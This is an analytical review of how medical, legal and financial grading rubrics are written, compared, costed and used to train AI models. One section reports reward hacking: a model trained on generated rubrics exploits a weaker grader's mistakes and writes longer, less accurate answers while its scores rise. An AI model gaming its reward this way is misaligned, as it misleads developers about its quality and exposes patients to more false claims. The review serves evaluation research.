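For each case, the researchers ranked the ten notes by each rubric and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes form 45 pairs. If two rubrics put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{45}$$

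A tau of 0.55 therefore means that the rubrics rank about 35 pairs in the same order and about 10 in the opposite order. With a tau of 0.38, the counts are about 31 and 14. The table gives the median for each version.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score of the notes | Tau, clinician and clinician | Tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
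| 3. More structured data | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer AI models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Models switched to cut costs | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On notes from the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly better with each other than with o3's. On notes from the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did.

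### Did o3's rubrics improve?

The study gives two reasons for the change. One is that scores came close to the maximum, which makes any two rankings agree less. For example, two rubrics might agree on every pair of notes except those in which both notes are nearly perfect, which they order at random. If five of the ten notes are nearly perfect, 10 of the 45 pairs are ordered at random, and tau averages 35/45, or 0.78. If eight are nearly perfect, 28 pairs are ordered at random, and the average tau falls to 17/45, or 0.38. Agreement may therefore have fallen because the notes improved, even if the clinicians were as consistent as before.

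Agreement between clinicians and o3 rose from an average of 0.38 over the first four versions to 0.44 over the last three. The study attributes the rise to better rubrics from o3. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, 823 in all, so the grader must have used the same rubrics for every version. Only the notes changed between versions, so better rubrics cannot explain the rise.

A more likely explanation is that the clinicians tied their criteria to the notes they had compared. A clinician who saw one note leave out a dose change might write a criterion that rewards including it, but that criterion cannot help rank the notes once they all include the change. o3 wrote its criteria without comparing notes, so its criteria may have lost less of their value as the notes improved. The treatment of ties could also matter, because at least a quarter of the later notes received full marks and the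 study does not explain how it ranked notes with equal scores.

The study describes generated rubrics as most reliable when scores are close together, and recommends them for detecting small declines in quality. The results from the early versions deserve more weight than this recommendation gives them, because the notes then varied widely in quality and a ranking was most informative. On those notes, a second clinician's rubric matched the first clinician's better than o3's did, by 0.13 to 0.16. The later results may reflect only how little difference in quality was left for the three rubrics to detect.

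Several features of the design also affect the comparison:

- **Only the clinicians' rubrics were tested.** Filtering out o3's weaker rubrics in a similar way might have raised its agreement with the clinicians.
- **The rubrics shared some content.** The two compulsory criteria could make up half of a four-criterion rubric from o3. The optional starter rubrics may also have raised the agreement between clinicians.
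- **The authors had different tasks.** o3's instructions limited it to documentation fidelity, meaning how accurately a note records what was said. The clinicians also considered safety and whether the clinical actions were appropriate.

Documentation fidelity is a favourable test for a model because the transcript contains most of the facts that a criterion needs. A model writing criteria for a question about chest pain has to get the medical facts from elsewhere, so the results do not extend to medical advice.

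Canvas Medical also had an interest in the outcome. It paid the clinicians, the notes came from its product, and cheap rubrics would make that product easier to develop. Four of the paper's nine authors work for the company, and the other five were among the clinicians who evaluated the notes.

### Ranking whole systems

Developers usually compare average scores over hundreds of cases, not ten notes on one patient, and averaging cancels some of the differences between rubric authors. For individual replies, scores from Dhole's generated rubrics correlated only moderately with those from the physicians' rubrics. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the oncology fellows' rubrics with GPT-5's, the 22 models ranked in almost the same order.

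Models that differ greatly in ability will probably keep their order under any sensible rubric. The order is less certain for close competitors and for successive versions of one product. Canvas Medical could have tested this by ranking its seven versions once with the clinicians' rubrics and once with o3's, but the paper gives only one set of scores.

### Training on physicians' and generated criteria

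Gunjal and colleagues directly tested how authorship affects training. They set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for evaluation and used about 3,500 others for training. Each training conversation had three rubrics: the physicians' original, one that o3-mini generated with a reference answer, and one generated without it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on each set of rubrics. For each question, the model produced 16 answers, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to give each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10.

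| Training method | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no grader | 20.4% |
| Grader without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader with a reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| Criteria generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Criteria generated with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' criteria had an advantage in this test, because the final scores came from rubrics that the same group of physicians had written. Criteria generated with a reference answer still did 1.1 points better, but that difference is too small to mean much. In another experiment in the same paper, a model trained on criteria that o3-mini had also generated with reference answers scored 37.2%, so details of the training can change the score by more than 1.1 points.

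The best result probably also relied on experts. HealthBench includes clinician-vetted ideal answers for 4,203 of its conversations, and o3-mini's reference answers probably came from there. If so, the experiment compared two ways of using physicians' knowledge: asking them for criteria, or asking them for a good answer and having a model derive criteria from it.

In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of generators, most of the benefit came from having criteria for each question at all, and much of the rest came from using a more capable generator. The trained model scored 23.9% with no rubric and 31.9% with criteria from Qwen-7B, a model of the same size. With criteria that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers, it scored 34.2%, almost the same as with physicians' criteria. These results weaken the paper's conclusion that expert guidance is crucial, which is based on the lower scores from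 criteria generated without a reference answer.

GPT-4o-mini's grading may have hidden some differences between authors. It gave one mark for the whole answer instead of judging each criterion, so it could overlook a criterion that only a physician would have written.

Later experiments also found small differences. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model combined several of its own answers into a substitute for a reference answer and wrote criteria from that. For two of the three models tested, training on these criteria worked about as well as training on HealthBench's physician-written ones. Yang and colleagues report that their reusable criteria, which slightly outperformed GPT-4.1's, were also competitive with the physicians' original rubrics. In the HealthRubrics experiments, Lyu and colleagues obtained better HealthBench scores with physician-revised drafts than with the unrevised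 ones.

These experiments suggest that a developer who wants a higher HealthBench score gains little or nothing by replacing good generated criteria with physicians' criteria. Even with similar scores, the answers may not be equally good.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes as a model learns to satisfy a rubric. *Reward hacking* means raising the score used in training without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with model-generated rubrics from *RubricHub*.

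A model in training can exploit a grader's mistakes as well as flaws in the rubric. To separate these effects, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one copy of a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with gpt-oss-120b, which is more accurate. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or implied something without stating it. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, so grading mistakes may have made their comparison of rubric authors even less reliable.

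A second problem occurred even with the better grader. The panel rated answers from the original model and from the copy trained with gpt-oss-120b, this time without seeing any rubric. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for questions like those used in training and for HealthBench.

| Quality | *RubricHub* questions, before training | After | HealthBench, before training | After |
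|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the answers more complete and much longer, but less accurate. Among 432 *RubricHub* questions with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the same three models preferred the trained model's answer 86% of the time when they used the rubric and 18% of the time when they didn't.

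Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. By their count, 90.2% of the weight in *RubricHub*'s rubrics goes to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or headings, and only 8.6% goes to avoiding faults or being correct throughout. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group to satisfying 42.5%, while the figure for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

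The simplest way to include more of what a rubric might reward is to write more. Answers to the *RubricHub* questions grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As answers to a question met more of the criteria for required content, they contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A patient reading these answers would therefore encounter more errors.

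AI models, not physicians, gave the ratings, and their instructions may have skewed the result. They were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Physicians without these instructions might have valued completeness more. Each version of the experiment was run only once, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality is a correlation. Still, ratings from all three AI judges showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

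The result also casts doubt on the comparisons between models trained on physician-written and generated criteria. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the trained model's score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.214 to 0.316, but the panel, judging without a rubric, rated its HealthBench answers slightly worse than before. A model can therefore score higher on physicians' criteria even when its answers have become longer and less accurate. Two models trained on criteria from different sources could have equal HealthBench scores even if one makes many more false claims.

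### Why equal rankings can train different models

An invented example shows how two rubrics can rank answers identically and still train models to behave differently. Both are for answers about the three-year-old with a fever. Each gives 8 points for listing signs that call for urgent care, 6 for saying that the paracetamol dose depends on weight, 4 for asking how much the child is drinking, and 2 for listing several ways to bring the fever down. Only one also deducts 9 points for recommending aspirin.

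| Invented answer | Rubric with the aspirin penalty | Rubric without it |
|---|---|---|
| A: urgent signs, dosing and the question about drinking | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: urgent signs and dosing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C: urgent signs only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D: all of A, plus a long list of remedies that includes aspirin | 0.55 | 1.00 |

If a researcher compares the rubrics on answers A, B and C, Kendall's tau is 1 and the missing penalty doesn't affect their ranking. In training, however, the model keeps producing new answers, and eventually one resembles D. The rubric without the penalty gives D the highest score, so training makes such answers more common. With the penalty, D scores well below A, and training makes them less common.

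A ranking test covers a fixed set of answers, usually from models that were never trained on the rubric. Training searches all the answers a model can produce for those that score highest, and these may score well only because the rubric has a gap. The agreement that Canvas Medical measured is therefore weak evidence of how a system trained on either kind of rubric would behave. Every criterion in that study, whether a clinician or o3 wrote it, begins with "Reward for" and carries positive points, so an invented finding would not lower a note's score unless some criterion rewarded accuracy.

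Training with rubrics that rank answers differently can still produce similar models. A rubric only has to favour better answers more often than worse ones, and two imperfect rubrics can both do that while disagreeing about many individual answers. This may be why authorship made so little difference to the scores in the training experiments.

Training on physicians' criteria might lead to fewer false claims, because those criteria penalise faults more. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate that 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is on avoiding faults and being correct, more than twice the share in *RubricHub*'s. But they trained only on *RubricHub*'s rubrics, so their results don't show whether a model trained on physicians' criteria would have made fewer false claims. Such a model could probably still make many errors without being penalised, since most of the errors that Farrow and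 colleagues inserted did not lower the score on the physicians' rubrics.

Answer length is weak evidence in the physicians' favour. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on physicians' criteria shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens (words or parts of words) to 425, and training on the reusable criteria shortened them to 364. One of the reusable criteria opposes long or redundant answers, which may explain some of the difference. Many of the tasks were also clinical notes, for which a short answer is often better, and the models were newer than the one Mahmoud and colleagues trained. Yang and colleagues do not report answer length after training on GPT-4.1's generated criteria, so the lengths cannot be compared by authorship.

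Most proposed remedies do not change who writes the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes *Rubric Dropout*, a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the list keeps changing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges 20 to 30 narrow criteria into two to five broader ones. *RubricArmor*'s own method repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, which is the closest of these to what a physician would do when revising a draft.

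Adding effective penalties is difficult. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the generated pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%, possibly because the pitfalls were too vague to catch real mistakes. A penalty also works only if the grader can recognise the fault, and GPT-4.1 often failed to do so with Farrow and colleagues' general penalties.

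## What criteria cost to write

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* reports that 20 Canvas Medical clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or $0.02 each. The study calls this a thousandfold difference. Generated rubrics are much cheaper, but the size of the gap depends on which rubrics and which expenses one counts.

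### Which rubrics to count

Clinicians wrote many rubrics that failed the acceptance test, and the study used only some of those that passed. The table divides the same 919 hours by three counts.

| Rubrics counted | Number | Minutes each | Cost each at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that clinicians wrote | 5,797 | 9.5 | $16 |
| Accepted | 3,108 | 17.7 | $29.50 |
| Used in the study | 1,646 | 33.5 | $56 |

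A team planning a similar benchmark has to pay for rubrics that fail as well as those it keeps, so $56 better reflects what this benchmark cost. It may overstate the cost of the next one, because the clinicians produced nearly four accepted rubrics per case when the study needed only two, and a better-planned project could have stopped earlier. The spare rubrics also keep some value if someone uses them later.

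The paper gives two counts of accepted rubrics, 3,108 in the text and 3,060 in a table, but the difference changes the cost by only about 50 cents. A larger doubt is that the 3,108 may include rubrics no clinician wrote. In a companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report that the experiments used 2,469 of the 3,108, which is exactly the sum of the 1,646 clinician rubrics and the 823 from o3.

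As well as writing criteria, clinicians spent these hours being trained, reading each transcript and chart, choosing the best and worst notes, and judging whether some cases were real or synthetic. They reported a median of 18 minutes per case, with a range of 5 to 30. Long behavioural-health conversations and oncology cases took more time, and half the clinicians became faster with practice.

The price of o3's rubrics is also uncertain, though this matters less. At $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the published token counts cost almost exactly $14. The calculation is supposed to allow five times as many output tokens for the model's reasoning. If the published output count omits this allowance, the total is about $53, or 6 cents per rubric.

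### What other medical projects paid

The $100 rate is an assumption and may not be what Canvas Medical paid. Physicians' pay for this kind of work varies widely. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, paid American physicians $200 an hour and others $125. At $200 an hour, each rubric that Canvas Medical used would have cost $112. Lyu and colleagues paid the physicians who revised HealthRubrics $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4, or about $8 an hour, to compare two answers and verify the rubric for them, which took about 30 minutes on average.

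Because of these differences, working time is easier to compare than money. The last column of the table applies the same $100 rate to every project.

| Project | Physicians' task | Minutes per rubric or case | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Revise a model's draft | 5.4 | $9 |
| *ProMedical* | Verify a rubric and compare two answers | 30 | $50 |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Compare notes and write a rubric | 33.5 | $56 |
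| *JHealthBench-L* | Adapt an existing rubric and review it twice | 60 (planned) | $100 |

Revising a draft was not always faster than writing a rubric. *JHealthBench-L* allotted 30 minutes for a specialist to adapt each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers, who also graded an answer in that time. Payments came to about 860,000 yen for 80 cases, or roughly 11,000 yen per case. The physicians who worked on HealthRubrics took about two minutes per review on average, which is little time to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria.

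Many medical projects do not report what their criteria cost to write. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) says only that its annotators received "appropriate compensation". *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes how physicians wrote and checked its criteria without giving their hours or pay. The studies that analyse HealthBench repeat its counts of physicians and criteria but give no costs. Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert writing prohibitive, citing the scale of such projects but no price.

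### Longer tasks outside medicine

Rubrics for long reports take far more work. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems that search the web and write research reports. People spent more than 2,800 hours on its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion. One person wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second revised them with the writer, and a third made final changes. At $100 an hour, each prompt would have cost about $2,800. That rate may be too high, because the writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds but were not specialists in the subject of each prompt.

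*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that an annotator took 10 to 20 hours per task in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to think of the task, write 15 to 60 criteria, and grade three answers with reasons for each decision. It doesn't give the rate of pay, but describes it as well above the minimum wage and often higher than the hourly pay of full-time jobs in these fields. At an assumed $100 an hour, each task would cost $1,000 to $2,000, not counting the reviewers' time.

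Having a model draft criteria can considerably reduce the hours needed. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark with 9,430 criteria that were extracted automatically and revised manually, with more than 400 hours of expert review, or about two and a half minutes per criterion. But the model extracted the criteria from articles that experts had already written, and the 400 hours do not include writing those articles.

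Published accounts of legal and financial benchmarks have the same gaps. *PRBench* used 182 professionals and had a second expert review each rubric, but its description of the process does not give their hours or pay. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to grade legal work, lawyers recruited through a data company typically received $100 to $150 an hour. Lawyers from participating firms worked through their firms' pro bono programmes for no extra pay, so their time cost the researchers nothing, but another team might have to pay for it.

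### What the thousandfold gap leaves out

Finding suitable experts costs money before they write anything. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test covering several professions, required candidates to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task, which a senior annotator reviewed. It then excluded experts whose work was poor or inconsistent. Canvas Medical's 919 hours include training but not the time staff spent recruiting and managing the clinicians.

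Reviewing criteria and settling disagreements add to the cost. Reviewers for *ProfBench* marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so a budget that covers only first drafts would be too small. Model-generated criteria also need review if a developer wants assurance that they are correct. If three experts vote on every criterion, as in *MedDialogRubrics*, and each vote takes 30 seconds, a 12-criterion rubric needs 18 minutes of expert time. Canvas Medical reports about the same amount of time for an accepted rubric.

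Having a model try to improve the wording instead can make criteria worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the human-written criteria with explanations and examples, agreement between AI and human graders fell by 15 to 20 percentage points. Adding short examples to the criteria had raised agreement by 3 or 4 points.

Generated rubrics also have running costs. A system that searches for medical evidence makes many more model calls than o3 needed for Canvas Medical's rubrics, and someone has to maintain its list of sources. When a guideline changes, a model can rewrite the affected criteria very cheaply, but an expert may still need to check the new ones.

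Grading costs money whether experts or models write the rubric, and it can cost far more than generating the criteria. Canvas Medical spent about $10,000 scoring notes from its seven versions of Hyperscribe, roughly 700 times the cost of o3's rubrics. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), grading each long report with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $0.27.

The cost of correcting a wrong criterion depends on whether developers use it for evaluation or training. In one HealthBench conversation, a user demands a yes or no on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. The physicians' rubric gives 2 points for a concise answer saying that such a mix *can* cure migraines. *JHealthBench-L* changed this to a penalty. In an evaluation, developers can correct the mistake by regrading some answers on that one criterion, which costs less than a cent per answer. But a model trained on the criterion may have learned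 to make false claims about cures. The developer then has to notice the problem, correct the rubric and repeat at least part of the training.

Repeating the grading alone would be expensive. If a model writes 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and a grader judges each answer on 12 criteria, one pass through the questions requires 1.92 million decisions. At the prices in *JHealthBench-L*, these would cost about $1,600 with one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash and $11,300 with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures exclude the computation for training and any harm to people who followed the model's advice.

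### A budget for 10,000 prompts

The following budget compares three ways of obtaining rubrics for 10,000 medical prompts: experts write them all, a model generates them all, or a model generates them all and experts write rubrics for a sample to check them against. It rests on these assumptions:

- The prompts already exist, and each needs one rubric with about 12 criteria.
- Experts and engineers cost $100 an hour.
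- An expert needs 33.5 minutes for each usable rubric, the Canvas Medical figure.
- When experts write all the rubrics, a colleague reviews each one for 15 minutes, as *JHealthBench-L* planned for each reviewer.
- Recruiting and managing the experts adds 10% to the cost of writing and reviewing.
- A generated rubric costs $0.25, including searches for evidence, automatic checks and failed attempts.
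- An engineer spends 100 hours building and monitoring the generator.
- For the sample, two experts separately write rubrics for the same 500 prompts. A third spends 15 minutes on each prompt comparing their rubrics with the generated one.
- In the first year, new medical guidance affects 5% of the prompts. Updating an expert's rubric takes 30 minutes, and the developer regenerates all the model's rubrics once.

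Only the 33.5-minute and 15-minute figures come from actual projects, and the 15 minutes was a planned time. The other amounts are guesses that a developer should replace with its own figures.

| Expense | All expert-written | All generated | Generated, with an expert sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write rubrics | $558,300 | – | $55,800 |
| Experts review or compare them | $250,000 | – | $12,500 |
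| Recruitment and management | $80,800 | – | $6,800 |
| Model generates rubrics | – | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Engineering | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Updates in the first year | $25,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$914,100** | **$15,000** | **$92,600** |

Expert writing costs about 60 times as much as generation in this budget. The ratio is not 1,000, mainly because generation also requires an engineer. If experts needed only 17.7 minutes per rubric, writing all the rubrics would cost about $625,000. Experts' hourly pay makes a bigger difference. At $200 an hour, the all-expert budget rises to $1.83 million and the budget with a sample to $170,000. At the $24 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, they fall to about $219,000 and $34,000.

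Having two experts write rubrics for each sampled prompt nearly doubles the cost of the sample, but it shows whether the model misses more of an expert's criteria than a second expert would.

Checking the sample can show how often the generated rubrics contain serious mistakes, but it does not correct the rubrics outside the sample. If 2% of all the rubrics reward something dangerous, that is about 200 rubrics, and the sample would contain about 10 of them. The developer could fix mistakes with a common cause, such as reversed penalties, by changing the instructions and regenerating everything for another $2,500. Most isolated mistakes, such as a wrong dose for one drug, would remain in the other 9,500 rubrics.

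To find those, experts would have to review every rubric. At the pace of the HealthRubrics physicians, their time would cost about $90,000, roughly as much as the whole budget when experts review only a sample. At the pace planned for *JHealthBench-L*, it would cost $1 million, more than having experts write all the rubrics themselves.

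## Law, finance and other professions

Doctors in different countries can rely on much of the same evidence about what a drug does. Law varies more by place, and recording a conversation may be legal in one state but a crime in another. In finance, a good plan depends on how much risk the client will accept. These differences could make experts more necessary, because a model may apply the wrong state's law or misjudge what the client wants. They also make one expert's rubric a weaker standard, because a colleague in another state or bank might have good reason to write a different one.

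### Three collections of human-written criteria

*PRBench* covers law and finance. Its legal writers all had law degrees, and its finance writers had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They based their questions on their own work and on what clients ask them. The questions involve 114 countries and territories and 47 American jurisdictions. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software then checked it against rules for writing criteria, such as limiting each criterion to one requirement.

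ProfBench, by Wang and colleagues, covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its writers could not use language models at any stage, and they had to justify each criterion in writing. The written justifications partly address the complaint that experts give no reasons for their criteria, although a justification does not have to cite a source.

ResearchRubrics, by Sharma and colleagues, tests research reports on many subjects. People wrote and reviewed every criterion so that a model's draft would not influence them. The writers were not subject specialists, so the criteria are not strictly expert-written.

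| | *PRBench* | ProfBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,100 | 80 | 101 |
| Criteria | 19,356 | about 2,450 | 2,593 |
| Criteria per task | 10 to 30 | 15 to 59 | about 26 on average |
| Writers | 182 professionals | 38 professionals | people with strong scientific or technical backgrounds |

The published agreement figures for *PRBench* and ProfBench mostly measure agreement on grading rather than on the criteria themselves. On 101 *PRBench* tasks, two experts who graded the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.813. HealthBench's physicians had a lower macro F1, but they applied general consensus criteria, while *PRBench*'s criteria are specific to individual questions, so the comparison doesn't show that legal and finance experts agree more than doctors do. *PRBench*'s only figure on the criteria themselves is a 93.9% approval rate for finished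 criteria.

ProfBench reports much higher agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 on 1,127 grading decisions. Its prompts are long and detailed, which leaves little room for interpretation. One consulting task concerns a company that plans to run after-school science classes in Hong Kong. The company can rent rooms for HK$500 an hour and wants to keep rent within 22% of its net tuition income, or about HK$550 an hour. The offer is within that limit, but the prompt requires the model to use the HK$550 figure. A consultant might ask the client why, but the model only has to follow the instruction, and graders can then check its arithmetic against the criteria.

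Stating the client's aims in full makes answers easier to grade, but it removes the professional's task of finding out what the client wants. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal practice, includes more of a professional's work because its consultation tasks require the model to identify the legal issues and clarify the key facts. These tasks resemble the medical conversations in which a good model asks for missing information.

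### When more than one answer is right

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveys how people and models grade written legal answers. In one German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 mock-exam papers without a points scheme. Each paper's highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another study, the spread was 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one. Shared criteria can therefore make lawyers more consistent, though this doesn't show that the criteria were right.

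German examination law also limits rubrics, because an examiner must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong for differing from the model solution. Nagl therefore recommends giving points for the argument, not just the conclusion.

This becomes difficult when an early decision determines what comes next. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has no reason to discuss B. If the total stays at 10, that candidate can earn at most 4 points for a sound solution, but if it falls to 4, a much shorter answer can earn full marks. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases. A model that derives criteria from one reference solution would probably include B for everyone, because the solution does not show which other paths are equally good.

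The finance generator built by Lee and colleagues handles a simpler version of the problem. If the evidence supports several ways of calculating a figure, the rubric lists an accepted value for each. An answer may use any one of these methods but cannot mix them.

Legal uncertainty may also divide experts more than medical uncertainty does. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medical evidence was unsettled. In a study of Thai bar-exam essays that Nagl describes, agreement among three examiners, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is complete agreement), was only 0.36, but it was 0.75 where the grading regulations were explicit. Where the regulations gave no rule, 22 of 26 AI graders scored in or near the range of the majority view, and none reproduced the examiners' defensible minority view. The study used only 15 answers and tested grading,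 but a model that writes criteria might also favour the majority view.

A rubric written by lawyers does not necessarily measure quality. In *JudgmentBench*, practising attorneys judged answers that researchers had designed to be at three levels of quality. According to Nagl, the attorneys' judgements correlated at 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used rubrics written by other attorneys. Rubrics might work better on real answers, which differ in the issues they cover, whereas the artificial answers were better or worse in every respect at once.

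A rubric can also miss a fundamental legal error, much as medical rubrics missed wrong doses. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. GPT-4o received the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded three judgments written by language models. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three.

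GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer grader might do better. But *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) points to a similar weakness. Lawyers who used its rubrics agreed closely with one another, while an AI grader gave too much credit because it confused similar legal concepts.

### A wiretapping charge in New Hampshire

One rubric in *PRBench* shows what a practitioner can add to published law. It is for a question from a defence lawyer in New Hampshire, who asks for the best strategy before a client's trial. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant, and the client stood in his driveway and filmed the officer with his phone. He now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The table lists six of the criteria in shortened form, with possible places for a model to find each one.

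| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| The law protects a conversation only if there is a reasonable belief that nobody will intercept it | +8 | State wiretapping statute |
| The charge requires a knowing intent to break the statute | +8 | State supreme court decision |
| The court should dismiss an indictment that does not allege this intent | +9 | The same decision and rules on indictments |
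| New Hampshire's statute differs from Massachusetts's | +5 | Comparison of the two statutes |
| The lawyer may wish to present the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss | +3 | Experience of local practice |
| Mentions other pretrial motions or defences, such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial | −8 to −10 | Judgement about this case |

A model with access to the statute could write the first criterion, but the fourth would require more care. The rubric also gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision in a Massachusetts case, and a model that relied on it might use the wrong state's wiretapping rules.

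The advice about the prosecutor depends on experience. An early conversation might persuade the prosecutor to drop the charge, but it would also reveal the defence's arguments. The lawyer cannot learn from the statute whether the conversation is worth having, because that depends on the prosecutor and on how much risk the client will accept.

The penalty also requires judgement. A model that wrote criteria from a manual of criminal procedure would probably reward a list of pretrial motions. The lawyer who wrote this rubric considered the list a serious fault, perhaps because it distracts from the strongest defence. Other lawyers might disagree, especially about motions to suppress evidence, since another criterion gives 6 points for saying that the search may have been illegal, a common reason for such a motion.

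Most of the positive points reward published law, and the advice about the prosecutor earns only 3. Kaul and Khurshid likewise found that published documents supported most of HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria. The wiretapping rubric also has overlapping criteria, despite *PRBench*'s rule against this. Three criteria worth 8 points each reward versions of the argument that the officer could not expect privacy, so an answer that omits it loses at least 24 points.

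A published finance rubric in *PRBench*, about a bank that needs to keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, has the same mixture of sources. It gives 10 points for the liquidity ratio formula, which a model could find in banking regulations. It gives another 7 points for using same-day borrowing first and longer loans only if the bank still needs them. That order reflects how a treasury desk works, and a regulation is less likely to state it.

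### What takes the place of a clinical guideline

| Field | Main sources for criteria | What can make a criterion outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Clinical guidelines and trials | A new edition or an important trial |
| Law | Statutes, court decisions and model solutions | An amendment or a new ruling |
| Finance | Company filings, market data, regulations and a firm's own policies | A new filing, a price change or a new policy |
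| Consulting | The client's instructions and data | A change in the client's plans |
| Science | Survey papers and original studies | New results |

A statute is in one way a better source of grading criteria than a clinical guideline, because it is binding, whereas a doctor may have a good reason to depart from a guideline. But a change in the law can suddenly make a legal criterion wrong. Nagl notes that the European Union postponed its rules for AI systems that grade exams until 2 December 2027. A rubric that required the previous date would now penalise a correct answer.

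Legal criteria also transfer poorly between countries. *LexRubric* (2026) has 12,337 expert-written criteria for 649 Chinese legal tasks, and warns that models with strong knowledge of other legal systems may do poorly. Adapting HealthBench for Japan required changes to emergency numbers and blood-pressure categories, but adapting legal criteria might require replacing the rule on which the whole answer depends.

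In finance, the right rubric depends on the date and the client's institution. Lee and colleagues point out that new filings change which figures are correct, so a rubric needs a cutoff date for the information an answer may use. Institutions also have different compliance rules, data and definitions of risk, so two banks could need different rubrics for the same question on the same day. A public test can represent only one standard.

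*FinProBench* (2026) derives its criteria from documents that finance professionals produced in their work and excludes textbook examples. These documents can show market practices that no regulation describes. They can also contain a firm's bad habits, since a client may accept a report that is wrong. *FinProBench* first writes a rubric for a professional role, then adapts it to each task, keeping 60% to 70% of the criteria.

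*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, reuses even more criteria. The finance experts who developed it wrote a single rubric with 129 criteria, 93 of which apply to every task. Each task's writer decides which of the other 36 apply. The developers argue that separate rubrics would repeat the same core criteria, cost more and be less consistent. A shared rubric makes sense for spreadsheets, which should all have correct formulas and a clear structure. It would suit medical questions less well, because they have less in common.

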